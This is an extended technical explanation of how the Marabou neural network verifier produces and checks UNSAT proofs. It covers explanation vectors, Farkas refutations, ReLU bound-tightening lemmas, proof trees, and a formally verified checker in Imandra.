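The vectors of x1 and x2 are zero because their bounds come from the query. The second vector, [1 0 0 1 0], adds equations 1 and 4. The variable b1 cancels, leaving x1 − x2 − f1 = 0, so the input bounds give f1 ≥ 2 − 1 = 1. The solver derived f1 ≥ 1 from b1 ≥ 1, but the explanation does not depend on that intermediate bound.

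The third vector is the one that refuted this leaf in the previous section, where it came from a row that simplex reached after three pivots. Here the solver has used only the original equations.

In Marabou 2.0, a component called BoundExplainer builds and updates these vectors (Wu et al.). The solver adds a vector to the proof only when it reaches a contradiction or learns a lemma that needs the vector. Otherwise, the next tightening of the same bound overwrites the vector.

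### Reading a bound from its vector

To recover the bound from f_u(x_i), a checker multiplies the vector by A. The result is an equation Σ c_j·x_j = 0, which may include x_i itself. Adding x_i to both sides gives

x_i = Σ (j ≠ i) c_j·x_j + (c_i + 1)·x_i

The largest value the right-hand side can take within the ground bounds is an upper bound for x_i. The smallest value, computed from f_l(x_i) instead, is a lower bound.

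If the vector is zero, every c_j is 0 and the equation becomes x_i = x_i, so the checker gets back the ground bound. If the vector comes from a single row, c_i is −1 and x_i disappears from the right-hand side. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this with four equations, the third of which is b3 = f2 − f1. The vector [0 0 1 0] selects that equation, and since f2 ≤ 1 and f1 ≥ 0, the checker obtains b3 ≤ 1, which is tighter than the query's bound of b3 ≤ 2.

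The coefficient c_i takes other values when the old bound of x_i has itself helped to produce the new one. This happens in the loop with p and q. Write the equations as ½·p − q = 0 and q + r − p = 0. The first tightening gives f_u(q) = [1 0], and the second gives f_u(p) = [1 0] + [0 1] = [1 1]. Adding the two equations leaves −½·p + r = 0, so the coefficient of p is −½ and the checker reads

p = r + ½·p ≤ 1 + ½·10 = 6

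which is exactly the bound the solver had found. (Solving −½·p + r = 0 for p would give the stronger bound p ≤ 2, but that takes a division, and the checker gets by without any.) After the next round the vector is [1.5 1.5], the coefficient of p on the right has fallen to ¼, and the bound is 1.5 + 2.5 = 4. With further rounds the vector approaches [2 2] and the bound approaches 2. However long the loop runs, the solver stores only the latest vector for each bound.

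The c_i + 1 rule depends on the sign of the vector. For the three-input network introduced earlier, the PICID paper by Isac and colleagues proves b2 ≥ 0 with the vector [0 −1 0 0 0], which gives −2·i2 − i3 + b2 = 0. This equation is correct, and solving it for b2 gives b2 = 2·i2 + i3 ≥ 0. But b2 has the coefficient +1, so the rule would put 2·b2 on the right and yield a much weaker bound. Under the 2022 convention, the vector has to be [0 1 0 0 0].

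### Why the vectors are always enough

Let R_u(x_i) stand for the right-hand side that the checker computes from f_u(x_i), which is f_u(x_i)·A·V + x_i, and let R_l(x_i) be the same expression with f_l(x_i). Both equal x_i in every solution, because A·V = 0 there. The solver maintains the following invariant. When the variables range over their ground bounds:

- the maximum of R_u(x_i) is at most u'(x_i)
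- the minimum of R_l(x_i) is at least l'(x_i)

So each vector proves at least the bound that the solver has recorded. The proof is by induction on the number of tightenings.

Before any tightening, the vectors are zero, both expressions are just x_i, and the dynamic bounds equal the ground bounds. The invariant holds.

Now suppose it holds and the solver tightens the upper bound of x_i with the row x_i = Σ c_j·x_j. Multiplying the new f_u(x_i) by A·V and adding x_i gives

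R_u(x_i) = Σ (c_j > 0) c_j·f_u(x_j)·A·V + Σ (c_j < 0) c_j·f_l(x_j)·A·V + (Σ c_j·x_j − x_i) + x_i

The last two x_i terms cancel. Each remaining c_j·x_j can then join the term that contains the vector of x_j, which completes the expression R_u(x_j) or R_l(x_j):

R_u(x_i) = Σ (c_j > 0) c_j·R_u(x_j) + Σ (c_j < 0) c_j·R_l(x_j)

The 1 in c_i + 1 comes from this regrouping. Without it, existing explanations could not be combined correctly into a new one.

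The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima of its terms. A term with positive c_j is largest when R_u(x_j) is largest, and by the induction hypothesis that is at most u'(x_j). A term with negative c_j is largest when R_l(x_j) is smallest, which is at least l'(x_j). Therefore

max R_u(x_i) ≤ Σ (c_j > 0) c_j·u'(x_j) + Σ (c_j < 0) c_j·l'(x_j)

and the right-hand side is the new u'(x_i). The argument for lower bounds is the same with the directions reversed.

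The solver can overwrite the old vector of x_i without invalidating the proofs of other variables' bounds. Some of those bounds may have been derived from the earlier bound of x_i, but their vectors already contain its explanation and refer only to the original equations and ground bounds. If the proof were made of references between steps, overwriting a step would break the later steps that refer to it.

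The vector can also prove a tighter bound than the one the solver recorded. In the earlier example with q = b1 + p, the solver records q ≤ 8. The vector for this bound adds the three equations for b1, p and q, which leaves 2·x1 − q = 0, and from this a checker derives q ≤ 6. Propagation gave the weaker bound because it assumed that b1 and p could reach their maxima at the same time.

The induction assumes exact arithmetic. A solver that updates the vectors in floating point adds a little rounding error each time, so after many updates a vector may prove a slightly weaker bound than the recorded one.

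### When the bounds cross

The solver has found a contradiction when some variable has l'(x_i) > u'(x_i). Its two vectors then give a refutation of the kind that Farkas's lemma requires:

w = f_u(x_i) − f_l(x_i)

In the product w·A·V, the extra x_i in R_u(x_i) cancels the one in R_l(x_i), so w·A·V = R_u(x_i) − R_l(x_i). By the invariant, the maximum of this difference is at most u'(x_i) − l'(x_i), which is negative. This requires the ground bounds to be consistent, as in the lemma.

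For the leaf with both ReLUs active, the crossing variable is b2. Its upper bound of −2 has the vector [−2 1 0 −2 0], and its lower bound of 0 is a ground bound with a zero vector, so w equals the upper bound's vector.

In the branch where the first ReLU is inactive, the split sets b1 ≤ 0 as a ground bound, but propagation derives b1 ≥ 1. The query has only three equations in this branch, and the refutation is the coefficient vector [0 0 0] − [1 0 0] = [−1 0 0]. Combining the equations with these coefficients gives −x1 + x2 + b1 = 0. The left-hand side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, so it cannot equal 0.

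### Memory and arithmetic

With n variables and m equations, the solver keeps 2·n vectors of m entries each, which takes O(n·m) space regardless of how often it tightens a bound. A 300-ReLU ACAS Xu query has 910 variables and 605 equations, so the solver keeps 1,820 vectors containing about 1.1 million numbers, or roughly 8.8 megabytes at 8 bytes per number. Storing a full vector for every tightening would take more space than this after 1,820 tightenings.

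Both n and m grow with the number of ReLUs, so the memory grows with the square of that number. A network with 3,000 ReLUs and the same numbers of inputs and outputs would need nearly 900 megabytes. These figures count every entry, but many entries are zero, so a solver that stores only the nonzero ones needs less memory.

For ACAS Xu, the working vectors take little memory compared with those the solver has to keep permanently. Isac and colleagues counted an average of about 302,000 vectors per unminimised proof in their minimisation experiments. At 605 entries each, these vectors would take about 1.5 gigabytes.

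The scheme saves memory but requires more arithmetic. Tightening a bound with a row of k variables on the right takes k multiplications. Updating the bound's explanation takes up to k·m, because each of the k vectors has m entries. In ACAS Xu, the input of a neuron in a later hidden layer depends on the 50 neurons of the layer before it, so the bound takes about 50 multiplications and the explanation up to about 30,000. After many pivots, a row can contain all 305 non-basic variables. Updating an explanation with such a row takes up to about 185,000 multiplications, roughly as many as a pivot that rewrites every entry of the tableau.

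Many updates take far less computation, because the vector of any bound that is still a ground bound is zero and the solver can skip that vector. For example, when the solver tightens the input of a neuron in the first hidden layer directly from the input bounds, the new vector is just coef(e).

### Passing vectors down to a split

When the solver splits on a ReLU, the bounds that define the chosen phase become ground bounds in that branch, and the solver resets their vectors to zero. The branch inherits all the other dynamic bounds and their vectors, although the solver computed those vectors for the old ground bounds.

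The inherited vectors remain valid because a split can only tighten ground bounds. A vector for an upper bound uses the ground upper bounds of variables with positive coefficients and the ground lower bounds of variables with negative ones. Tightening these bounds can lower the upper bound that the vector proves but never raise it. In an example from the 2022 paper by Isac and colleagues, the vector for a variable y gives y = x − z. If x ≤ 4 and z ≥ 1, the vector proves y ≤ 3. If a split then lowers the upper bound of x to 2, the same vector proves y ≤ 1. The solver may keep using y ≤ 3 until it next propagates along that row, and the proof of y ≤ 3 is still correct.

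In the later encoding of the running example, the solver can deduce b1 ≥ 1 before any split, then f1 ≥ 1 from f1 = b1 + a1 and a1 ≥ 0, and then b2 ≤ −2, with the vector [−2 1 0 2 0]. If it then splits on the second ReLU, the active branch starts with the new ground bound b2 ≥ 0 and inherits b2 ≤ −2. These bounds contradict each other, so the solver can use the inherited vector to refute the branch without further work. In the 2022 encoding, an active phase also adds an equation, so each inherited vector needs an additional entry of 0.

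When a split adds a weaker bound than one the solver already has, resetting the vector to zero loses the proof of the stronger bound. For example, if the solver has deduced b1 ≥ 1 and a split adds b1 ≥ 0, a zero vector proves only b1 ≥ 0. The solver must either keep the stronger bound with its old vector or deduce it again.

Vectors don't remain valid when the solver backtracks. In the branch with b2 ≥ 0, the row f1 = −½·b2 gives f1 ≤ 0, with the vector [0 ½ 0 0 0]. Once the solver leaves the branch, the lower bound of b2 is −20 again, and the same vector proves only f1 ≤ 10. The solver therefore has to restore the earlier vectors along with the earlier bounds. For the ACAS Xu query, copying all the vectors at every split would use another 8.8 megabytes per level of the search, so it is better to save only those that change.

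The solver could have used the bound b2 ≤ −2 to finish the example without a split. The bound makes the second ReLU inactive, so f2 must be 0, which contradicts f2 ≥ 0.25. But the linear part of the query has a solution with f2 = 0.25, so no bound vector can prove f2 ≤ 0, and the deduction has to use the ReLU constraint.

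## How are bounds deduced from a ReLU justified?

No bound vector can prove f2 ≤ 0 in the running example, because the linear part has a solution with b2 = −4 and f2 = 0.25.

The ReLU constraint excludes this solution. The definition f = max(b, 0) amounts to three conditions:

- f ≥ b
- f ≥ 0
- f ≤ b or f ≤ 0

The first two are linear, but linear constraints cannot express the "or". For example, the pairs (b, f) = (−1, 0) and (1, 1) both satisfy f = ReLU(b). Any linear constraint that holds for both also holds for their midpoint, (0, 0.5), although ReLU(0) = 0.

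A deduction that relies on the "or" therefore needs more than a vector to justify it. Isac and colleagues (2022) store such a deduction as a bound-tightening lemma, which combines a vector justifying the bound that caused the deduction with the name of a rule about ReLUs.

### The five rules

The 2022 paper lists five rules for a constraint f = ReLU(b).

| Rule | Condition | Derived bound | Why it is sound |
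|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l(f) > 0 | b ≥ l(f) | The output is positive, so the ReLU is active and b = f. |
| 2 | l(b) > 0 | f ≥ l(b) | The output is never smaller than the input. |
| 3 | none | b ≤ u(f) | The input is never greater than the output. |
| 4 | u(b) ≤ 0 | f ≤ 0 | The input is never positive, so the output is 0. |
| 5 | u(b) > 0 | f ≤ u(b) | The output is either b or 0, and neither exceeds u(b). |

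The solver applies a rule only when the derived bound is tighter than the one it already has.

Rules 1 and 5 need their conditions to be sound. Every ReLU has f ≥ 0, so if rule 1 also applied when l(f) = 0, it would give b ≥ 0 and make every ReLU active. If rule 5 applied when u(b) is negative, a neuron with u(b) = −2 would get f ≤ −2, which contradicts f ≥ 0, and any query with such a neuron would be reported UNSAT. The condition in rule 2 only avoids useless work, because f ≥ l(b) is always true but adds no information when l(b) ≤ 0.

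### Which rules are linear?

In the 2022 encoding, no equation links b and f until a split puts the ReLU in its active phase and adds f = b. Before that split, even the simplest bound deduced from the ReLU needs a lemma. In the paper's example, b and f both start with an upper bound of 7. The solver then finds that f ≤ 5, and rule 3 gives b ≤ 5.

The later encoding has the equation f − b − a = 0 with a ≥ 0 from the start. Rules 2 and 3 then follow by interval propagation:

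- f = b + a ≥ l(b) + 0
- b = f − a ≤ u(f) − 0

In the running example, f2 ≤ 0.5 gives b2 ≤ 0.5, and the vector [0 0 0 0 1] proves this by selecting the equation f2 − b2 − a2 = 0. The solver can update this vector like any other and doesn't need a lemma, though it may still store one. The proof-minimisation paper by Isac and colleagues uses the later encoding, yet illustrates lemmas with the same kind of step, from f ≤ 5 to b ≤ 5.

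The new equation does not replace the other three rules, because they need an upper bound on a. The encoding sets u(a) = u(f) − l(b), which is too loose to help. For rule 1, the equation gives

b = f − a ≥ l(f) − u(a) = l(b) − (u(f) − l(f))

which is never better than the old bound l(b). For rules 4 and 5, it gives

f = b + a ≤ u(b) + u(a) = u(f) + (u(b) − l(b))

which is never better than u(f).

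A tighter bound on a would recover some of the lost precision. Since a = f − b equals ReLU(−b), it is at most −l(b) when l(b) is negative. If b lies in [−1, 3] and f ≥ 2, then a ≤ 1, and the equation gives b ≥ 1 and f ≤ 4, whereas rules 1 and 5 give the tighter bounds b ≥ 2 and f ≤ 3.

The bounds don't follow from the rest of the tableau either. The solution with b2 = −4 and f2 = 0.25 satisfies all the linear constraints, but it violates the bounds b2 ≥ 0.25 and f2 ≤ 0 that rules 1 and 4 would give. Rule 5 gives f1 ≤ 4 because the input bounds give b1 ≤ 4, but the linear constraints also allow b1 = 2 and f1 = 10, with a1 = 8, b2 = −20 and a2 = 20.25.

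Once the solver has established that a ReLU is active, it can set a ≤ 0, and a bound on either b or f then gives a bound on the other without further lemmas. In the three-input network of the PICID paper by Isac and colleagues, b2 is never negative, so the second ReLU is active and a lemma derives the bound a2 ≤ 0. The rule for deriving a ≤ 0 is not among the original five, which predate the variable a.

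### The running example with one lemma

Rule 4 settles the running example without a split. The second equation is −2·f1 − b2 = 0. Since f1 ≥ 0, it gives b2 ≤ −2·0 = 0, so the rule applies and f2 ≤ 0. The solver records the following lemma:

| Part of the lemma | Content |
|---|---|
| Causing bound | b2 ≤ 0 |
| Vector for the causing bound | [0 1 0 0 0] |
| Rule | rule 4, applied to f2 = ReLU(b2) |
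| Derived bound | f2 ≤ 0 |
| Where it holds | the root and everything below it |

The query requires f2 ≥ 0.25, so the bounds of f2 now contradict each other, and the refutation consists only of the name f2. The complete proof has one node and one lemma, whereas the proof tree in the 2022 paper has two splits and three leaves for the same network and property.

The one-lemma proof uses no bounds on x1 or x2, so it would work for any input region.

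Rule 1 gives another one-lemma proof by working backwards from the output. It derives b2 ≥ 0.25 from the causing bound f2 ≥ 0.25. The causing bound is already a ground bound, so its vector is zero. The vector [0 1 0 0 0] then refutes the node, because −2·f1 − b2 is at most −0.25.

A solver without lemmas would have to split on the second ReLU and refute both branches. Rule 4 is in effect a case split worked out once for all ReLUs. A lemma saves more work early in a search, because after a split the solver may have to repeat the rest of the argument in both branches.

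### Why the derived bound becomes a ground bound

No vector can derive f2 ≤ 0 from the existing ground bounds, so the solver makes it a new ground bound and resets the corresponding vector to zero. Later vectors can then use the bound directly, like a bound from the query. Existing vectors stay valid, as they do after a split.

(The proof-minimisation paper uses "ground bound" differently, for the causing bound of a lemma, and calls the derived bound the "learned bound".)

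The solver overwrites the vector for a dynamic bound when it finds a better bound, but it cannot simply do the same with a lemma, because a later vector may depend on the lemma. The checker will then need the lemma's justification. Each stored lemma therefore adds a vector to the proof, unless the solver later finds that nothing uses the lemma.

The order of the lemmas also matters. Suppose one lemma derived f ≤ 0 from b ≤ 0 by rule 4, and another derived b ≤ 0 from f ≤ 0 by rule 3. If each could justify the other, the pair would "prove" any neuron inactive. A lemma's vector may therefore use only ground bounds that were in place before the lemma was derived. Isac and colleagues number lemmas chronologically and, when tracing a lemma's dependencies, consider only those with lower numbers.

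A lemma holds at the node where the solver learned it and at all the nodes below, but not necessarily elsewhere. In the branch of the running example where the first ReLU is inactive, f1 ≤ 0, so b2 = −2·f1 ≥ 0. The second ReLU is therefore active, which gives the lemma a2 ≤ 0. The input x1 = 2, x2 = 0 belongs to the other branch and gives f1 = 2, b2 = −4 and f2 = 0, so a2 = 4 and the lemma is false. The solver must drop such a lemma when it backtracks out of the branch.

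### Why the checker must know the rules

To check a lemma, the checker first computes the causing bound from the lemma's vector. It must then confirm that the named rule turns this bound into the derived one. Arithmetic on the equations cannot confirm this, because the ReLU constraint is not one of them, so the rule must already be known to be sound.

The 2022 paper therefore requires the solver and the checker to use a list of rules fixed in advance. If a proof could introduce its own rules, a solver that omitted the sign condition from rule 5 could include the faulty version, and the checker would have no basis for rejecting it. With a fixed list, someone has to examine only a few short arguments for the rules, and only once. A user then has to trust these arguments as well as the checker's code.

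The sign conditions also make some lemmas sensitive to rounding. Suppose the solver computed the vector in the running example as [0.000001 1 0 0 0]. The extra multiple of x1 − x2 − b1 can be as large as 0.000014, so the vector would prove only b2 ≤ 0.000014. An exact checker would reject the use of rule 4, which requires a bound of 0 or less. Rule 5 would still give f2 ≤ 0.000014, enough to contradict f2 ≥ 0.25, but the lemma cites rule 4. The stronger causing bound b2 ≤ −2, which uses the input bounds, would still satisfy rule 4 after such a small error.

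Not every checker accepts lemmas. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates made up of case splits and leaf vectors, and Isac and colleagues list support for lemmas in that checker as future work. PICID instead writes out each ReLU deduction as logical steps from the function's definition, so a general-purpose checker can verify it without a list of ReLU rules.

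### Max-pooling, leaky ReLU and other functions

Marabou's own proofs also cover leaky ReLUs and max-pooling. For the proof-minimisation paper, Isac and colleagues trained a small network to classify wines from their chemical composition, with 64 ReLU, 32 leaky ReLU and 16 max-pooling neurons. They ran 177 queries to check whether small changes to an input could change the classification. Without minimisation, Marabou returned UNSAT for 163 queries and SAT for 12, and the other two ran out of time or memory. On the 99 UNSAT queries that every tested configuration solved, the unminimised proofs averaged about 55,000 vectors and took Marabou's checker 2.7 seconds.

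The paper does not list the rules for the two additional functions, but the definitions determine which deductions are sound. A max-pooling neuron outputs the largest of its inputs. For two inputs, Wu and colleagues encode y = max(x1, x2) with two extra variables:

- y − x1 = a1, with a1 ≥ 0
- y − x2 = a2, with a2 ≥ 0

A split then sets either a1 ≤ 0 or a2 ≤ 0, so that y equals one of the inputs. As with ReLU, the equations already give the lower bounds y ≥ l(x1) and y ≥ l(x2), and the upper bounds x1 ≤ u(y) and x2 ≤ u(y). An upper bound on y needs a rule:

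y ≤ max(u(x1), u(x2))

This rule has two causing bounds, so its lemma may need two vectors. The 2022 definition allows this because it requires a vector for each current bound used in the deduction. Another sound rule fixes the phase. If x1 is at least 1 and x2 is at most 0.5, the maximum must be x1, so the solver can set a1 ≤ 0.

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope s instead of replacing them with 0. For s below 1, f = max(b, s·b), so f satisfies the linear inequalities f ≥ b and f ≥ s·b. Deducing upper bounds on f and lower bounds on b again requires rules. With s = 0.1, for example, b ≤ −1 gives f ≤ −0.1. We can also deduce more about b from a lower bound on f than with an ordinary ReLU, since f ≥ −0.1 implies b ≥ −1 here, whereas an ordinary ReLU satisfies f ≥ 0 for any input.

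Isac and colleagues also name absolute value and sign as functions the method could cover. For f = |b|, an upper bound on f would depend on both bounds of b, since f ≤ max(u(b), −l(b)). They leave sigmoid and tanh for future work. These functions are curved, so no finite number of splits can reduce them exactly to linear constraints.

The newer tools cover fewer functions than Marabou's own proofs. PICID currently handles only ReLU, although Isac and colleagues expect that extending it to other piecewise-linear functions will be straightforward. The extension would require a way to represent each function's phases in the logical part of the proof, and a version of each bound rule in the standard format. The Imandra checker of Desmartin and colleagues accepts ReLU and the identity function.

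## How do case splits join these pieces into one proof, and how is it checked?

A Farkas vector refutes one set of linear constraints, and a lemma justifies one bound. A search with case splits produces many of these, most of which hold only for particular ReLU phases. The proof tree joins them into a proof of the whole query. Its root is the original query, each inner node is a case split, and each leaf holds a refutation. Any node can also hold lemmas.

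### How the tree follows the search

When the solver splits on a ReLU, it adds two children to the current node, one for each phase. Each child stores only the constraints that fix its phase, which become ground bounds with zero vectors, and inherits everything else from its parent. In the 2022 encoding, the active-phase child also stores the equation f = b. After refuting one child, the solver stores the refutation in the tree, restores the parent's bounds and vectors, and turns to the other child. Isac and colleagues added proof-tree construction to Marabou by extending the component that already managed splitting and backtracking, so the proof tree has the same shape as the search.

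Refuting both children refutes the parent, because every solution of the parent is also a solution of at least one child. Any real run of the network has b ≤ 0 or b ≥ 0. If b ≤ 0, then f = 0, and the run satisfies the inactive child's constraints. If b ≥ 0, then f = b and a = 0, and the run satisfies the active child's constraints. Repeating this argument from the leaves up to the root shows that the original query has no solution.

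The argument works only if the two children are opposite phases of the same ReLU. Suppose the query in the running example allowed y in [0, 0.5]. The answer would then be SAT, because x1 = 2 and x2 = 0 give y = 0. But a faulty solver could still produce a tree with these two children, in the later encoding:

- first ReLU inactive, refuted by [−1 0 0 0 0]
- second ReLU active, refuted by [−2 1 0 2 0]

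Both refutations are correct, but the tree omits the case where the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive. Every input in the region belongs to that case, so a checker that looked only at the leaves would accept a false proof.

Only siblings have to match in this way. Different branches may split on different ReLUs and in different orders.

### The running example as a tree

The tree that Isac and colleagues published for the running example has two splits and three leaves. It uses the 2022 encoding, so the root has three equations and each active phase adds one.

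| Node | Constraints added | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Root | none | split on the first ReLU |
| First ReLU inactive | b1 ≤ 0, f1 ≤ 0 | leaf with [−1 0 0] |
| First ReLU active | f1 = b1, b1 ≥ 0 | split on the second ReLU |
| First active, second inactive | b2 ≤ 0, f2 ≤ 0 | leaf with the name f2 |
| Both active | f2 = b2, b2 ≥ 0 | leaf with [−2 1 0 −2 0] |

The two vectors are the ones worked out earlier, and the name f2 stands for the contradiction between the bounds f2 ≥ 0.25 and f2 ≤ 0.

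Every input in the region belongs to the middle leaf. Since x1 − x2 lies between 1 and 4, the first ReLU is always active. That puts b2 between −8 and −2, so the second ReLU is always inactive and the output is 0. The other two leaves only rule out phases that never occur, but the proof must include them because the solver split before it had established either ReLU's phase.

A solver that started with the second ReLU would have needed only one split. Its inactive child again has the clash on f2. In the active child, b2 − f2 = 0 becomes the fourth equation, and the vector [0 1 0 1] adds it to the second equation, −b2 − 2·f1 = 0. The result is

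−2·f1 − f2 = 0

Since f1 ≥ 0 and f2 ≥ 0.25, the left-hand side is at most −0.25. This holds in both phases of the first ReLU, because f1 ≥ 0 in each. In the later encoding, the vector is [0 1 0 0 −1], which gives −2·f1 − f2 + a2, and the split adds the bound a2 ≤ 0.

This query has valid proofs with five nodes, three nodes and one node, including the one-lemma proof from the previous section. Because a query can have many valid proofs, a checker has to check that each step is valid and cannot just compare the proof with an expected one.

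### The checking algorithm

The checker takes the query and the proof tree and works as follows:

1. Compare the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints at the root with those in the query, and reject the proof if they disagree.
2. Visit the nodes depth first. On entering a child, tighten the bounds as its split requires and add its equation, if it has one.
3. Check the node's lemmas in order. For each one, compute the causing bound from the lemma's vector and the current ground bounds, confirm that the named rule gives the derived bound, and add the derived bound to the ground bounds.
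4. At an inner node, confirm that the children are the two phases of one ReLU in the query. Visit both, restoring the node's own bounds in between.
5. At a leaf with a vector w, compute w·A and its maximum within the current bounds, and accept the leaf if the maximum is negative. At a leaf with a variable's name, accept it if that variable's lower bound is above its upper bound.
6. Accept the proof if every check succeeds.

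If a check fails, the checker can report which node caused the failure, so a user knows which part of the search to examine.

In 2023, Desmartin and colleagues worked through a small example with three ReLUs. The output is y = f3, and the query requires y ≥ 2. The bounds include f1 ≥ 0 and f2 ≤ 1. The last two of the four equations are

- f2 − f1 − b3 = 0
- y − f3 = 0

The tree has a lemma at the root and one split, on the third ReLU. The checker starts with the lemma, whose vector [0 0 1 0] selects the third equation. That gives b3 = f2 − f1 ≤ 1, and rule 5 then gives f3 ≤ 1. The checker then confirms that the two children are the phases of the third ReLU. In the active child, the new equation is b3 − f3 = 0, and the leaf's vector [0 0 1 −1 1] gives f2 − f1 − y, which is at most 1 − 0 − 2 = −1. In the inactive child, f3 ≤ 0, so a vector such as [0 0 0 −1] gives f3 − y, which is at most −2.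 Every check succeeds, so the checker accepts the proof.

The split was unnecessary because, after the lemma, [0 0 0 −1] would already have refuted the root, since f3 − y is at most 1 − 2 = −1. The checker follows the tree and doesn't look for such shortcuts.

A checker can also test a causing bound by refuting its opposite, as the 2024 version by Desmartin and colleagues does. To confirm b3 ≤ 1, it assumes b3 > 1 and adds up four expressions:

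(f2 − f1 − b3) + (1 − f2) + f1 + (b3 − 1) = 0

In any solution, the first expression would be 0, the next two at least 0, and the last one strictly positive. The sum would then be positive, but it is 0, so b3 > 1 is impossible. This method lets the checker use almost the same code for lemmas and leaves. The only difference is that a lemma's total may be 0, because the assumed inequality is strict.

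### Why checking needs no search and no division

A solver has to choose which ReLU to split on, which variables to pivot and which bounds to tighten, and poor choices can multiply its work. The proof tree contains the results of those choices, so the checker doesn't have to make them, and its running time depends mainly on the size of the proof.

For an ACAS Xu query, a checker that skips zeros needs roughly 15,000 multiplications per leaf, including those for the maximum. The matrix A has about 550,000 entries, but only about 14,000 are nonzero, because each neuron depends only on the layer before it.

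The checker never pivots, so it avoids the divisions that can magnify the solver's rounding errors. It only multiplies, adds and compares, and the c_i + 1 rule lets it compute a bound from a vector without solving for the variable. Isac and colleagues point out that this makes the checker more numerically stable than the solver, although floating-point multiplication and addition still introduce rounding errors.

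Leaving out division also makes exact checking simpler. Every floating-point number is an integer times a power of 2, and sums and products of such numbers have the same form. If the proof and the query contain only floating-point numbers, an exact checker needs only integers of unlimited size and never has to handle a fraction like 1/3.

### What remains trusted

With a checked proof, the user no longer has to trust the solver's pivots, splits or bound tightening. Isac and colleagues propose trusting the checker instead, as is common with other proof-producing solvers. A bug in the checker could still cause it to accept a wrong answer. For example, if it didn't compare siblings, it would accept the false proof given earlier.

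The 2022 checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could compute a slightly negative maximum for a combination whose true maximum is 0 or slightly positive. It could then accept a leaf that has a solution.

The user must also trust that the query describes the right network and property, because another program produces it from the network file and the user's specification. If that program drops a bias or reverses an inequality, the solver can produce a valid proof about the wrong network or property, and the checker will accept it. Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query before proof production starts, is also unchecked.

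A verified translation from the specification to the query would remove part of this risk. It could start from Vehicle, a language for writing neural network specifications, which a compiler can then pass to verifiers and theorem provers. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) still lists connecting Vehicle to checked verifier proofs as future work.

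### A verified checker in Imandra

Desmartin and colleagues reimplemented the checker in Imandra to address the risks from its code and arithmetic. Imandra is both a theorem prover with exact arithmetic and a programming language based on a subset of OCaml, so the program that checks the proofs is the same one that the theorems are about. Verifying a C++ checker might require reasoning about a separate model of it.

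In the 2025 version, Desmartin and colleagues prove as their main theorem that the query has no solution if the checker accepts a proof tree for it. They use induction on the tree. For a leaf, they use the easy direction of Farkas's lemma, whose proof takes nearly 200 lines in Imandra. For an inner node, they show that any solution of the node lies within the bounds of at least one of its children.

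That second step uses the same two cases as the argument above and checks the bounds of each variable in turn. Further lemmas prove that the vectors and the matrix still have matching sizes as the checker moves down the tree.

The theorem guarantees that the checker never accepts a tree for a query that has a solution, but not that it accepts every correct proof. Some proofs need small changes. For instance, when the Imandra checker enters an inactive child, it sets both bounds of f to 0, even if the old lower bound was higher. This is safe because a looser bound can only make a refutation harder. But in the running example it replaces f2 ≥ 0.25 with f2 ≥ 0, which removes the clash on f2. The checker's leaves hold only vectors anyway, so this leaf would need a vector such as [0 0 1 0 0], which gives f2 − y. That is at most 0 − 0.25.

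The checker also accepts splits on a single variable, where one child has x ≤ k and the other has x ≥ k for some constant k. Such a split covers every solution because any number is at most k or at least k. A solver can use these splits, for example, to divide the input region.

Desmartin and colleagues turned lemmas off in Marabou for their experiments because the theorem does not cover them. In 2024 they had reported separate Imandra proofs for eight ReLU rules.

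They tested the checker on two sets of queries, one about a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide and the other about a network that steers a robot. The table gives average times per query.

| | Collision prediction | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Solving with Marabou | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Checking with the C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
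| Checking with Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof. The Imandra checker took nearly five times as long as Marabou took to find the answers, and roughly 900 to 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker. Waiting another half minute for a verified check seems acceptable for a safety-critical system. But both networks are much smaller than those in ACAS Xu, and the tests left out all proofs of 5 megabytes or more.

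On the larger proofs from five ACAS Xu queries, the first version of the Imandra checker, from 2023, took between 5 and 37 minutes, compared with 3 to 15 seconds for the C++ checker. Another Imandra configuration took between 11 and 50 seconds by storing only the nonzero entries of each vector and accepting all lemmas without checking them, but it would have missed a false lemma. Desmartin and colleagues found that lemmas account for most of a proof's size and most of the checking time, so leaving them unchecked removes much of the protection.

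They attribute the slowness partly to exact arithmetic and partly to storing vectors as lists, and they expect better data structures to help. Lists are easy to reason about, but a program has to step through the first 99 entries to read the hundredth. In the PICID paper, Isac and colleagues write that they know of no other formally verified checker for such proofs, and that this checker's lack of support for basic solver optimisations limits it to small networks.

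Users of the Imandra checker still have to trust Imandra and the code that reads the proof file. The theorem also takes the query as given, so whether the query matches the network remains unverified.

### How long can a proof tree be?

Every UNSAT query has a finite proof tree, because the solver can keep splitting until each ReLU has a definite phase, as Katz and colleagues do in their proof that Reluplex can always reach an answer. Each leaf is a linear problem, which simplex can decide. Splitting on all n ReLUs gives 2ⁿ leaves, or about 2·10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs of ACAS Xu.

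Most real trees are far smaller, because the solver can usually refute a branch after fixing only a few phases. The 113 ACAS Xu proofs in the 2022 experiments had about 1.46 million leaves in total, an average of about 13,000 per proof, which is fewer than the 16,384 leaves in a full tree over 14 ReLUs.

But some queries do force an exponentially large tree. Take an odd number n of inputs, each in [−1, 1], and ask for an input where every |x_i| equals 1 and the x_i add up to 0. No such input exists, because an odd number of 1s and −1s cannot add up to 0. A network can compute |x_i| as 2·ReLU(x_i) − x_i. (To carry x_i itself through a hidden layer, it can use ReLU(x_i + 2) − 2, since x_i + 2 is always positive.)

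When ReLU(x_i) is active, the condition |x_i| = 1 forces x_i to be 1, and when it is inactive, x_i must be −1. Until the solver fixes the phase, the linear constraints allow any value of x_i between −1 and 1, so the undecided inputs can cancel the sum of the decided ones. For example, suppose n is 101 and a branch has made 30 ReLUs active and 10 inactive. The decided inputs add up to 20, and the other 61 can add up to −20, so the linear constraints have a solution and no Farkas vector can refute the branch.

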